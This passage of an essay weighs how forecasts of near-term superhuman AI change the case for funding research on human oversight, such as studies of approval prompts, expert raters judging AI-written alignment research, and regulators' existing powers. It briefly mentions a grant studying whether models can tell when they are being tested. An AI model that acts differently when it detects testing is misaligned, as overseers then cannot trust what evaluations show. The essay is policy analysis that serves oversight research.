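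The formula leaves out much, including the chance that a study fails or that nobody acts on its result, but it helps show where reviewers disagree. Two reviewers who both rate the approval-prompt study poorly may still disagree about every number in its row.

### How short forecasts cut both ways

If superhuman systems arrive within a few years, research on current systems has less time to be useful, and grants are slow by comparison. The Alignment Project made its first awards about seven months after it launched. One of them, a two-year grant to the ELLIS Institute (2026), funds research on whether models can tell when they are being tested. A study of approval prompts on the same schedule would end in early 2028.

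Open Philanthropy observed in its early 2025 call that agents still failed at many tasks a human expert could finish in a day. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents could complete some research tasks that take people a few days. A two-year study of the earlier agents would have described agents that few people still used by the time it finished.

Researchers feel this pressure too. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that people who expect AI to take off within two years may feel they can't stand around writing papers. That attitude favours quick experiments over careful ones, and could lead people to neglect the long studies that would show whether an overseer's attention lasts.

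But forecasts that superhuman AI will arrive soon also weaken the case for the main alternative, fundamental research. Open Philanthropy acknowledges that such research often takes years or even decades to produce anything usable. If superhuman systems arrive sooner than that, people will have to oversee the systems that come just before them with whatever screens, alarms and rules exist at the time. A three-month experiment that improves one of those could then be worth more than a better theory that arrives too late to use.

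Another response to short forecasts is to have AI do the alignment research. *Can we safely automate alignment research* points out that the work may have to happen very fast and that human researchers are slow and scarce. Automated research would still depend on human judgement at difficult points, though a funder might conclude that money for studying people would do more good if spent on automation. Bowkis and colleagues note that existing scalable oversight methods assume one person can judge each part of a hard question correctly, when experts may disagree. They consider it an open question how far people can judge the parts of an alignment problem more reliably than the whole.

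Finding out requires experiments on human judgement, and automation makes them more urgent. A forecast of short timelines can therefore strengthen the case for some research on raters, even though the non-transfer argument is strongest for their role. In the useful study, experts would judge AI-written alignment research now, before anyone relies on such judgements to release the next model. Measuring how often the public spots a chatbot's factual errors would contribute much less.

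For institutional accountability, the effect depends on whether regulators already have the powers being studied. Research meant to shape a new law may come too late, because the EU has postponed its human oversight rules until December 2027 at the earliest. Research on how to use an existing power, such as the subpoena power California used on OpenAI, could help within months and would still be useful if the short forecasts turned out to be wrong.
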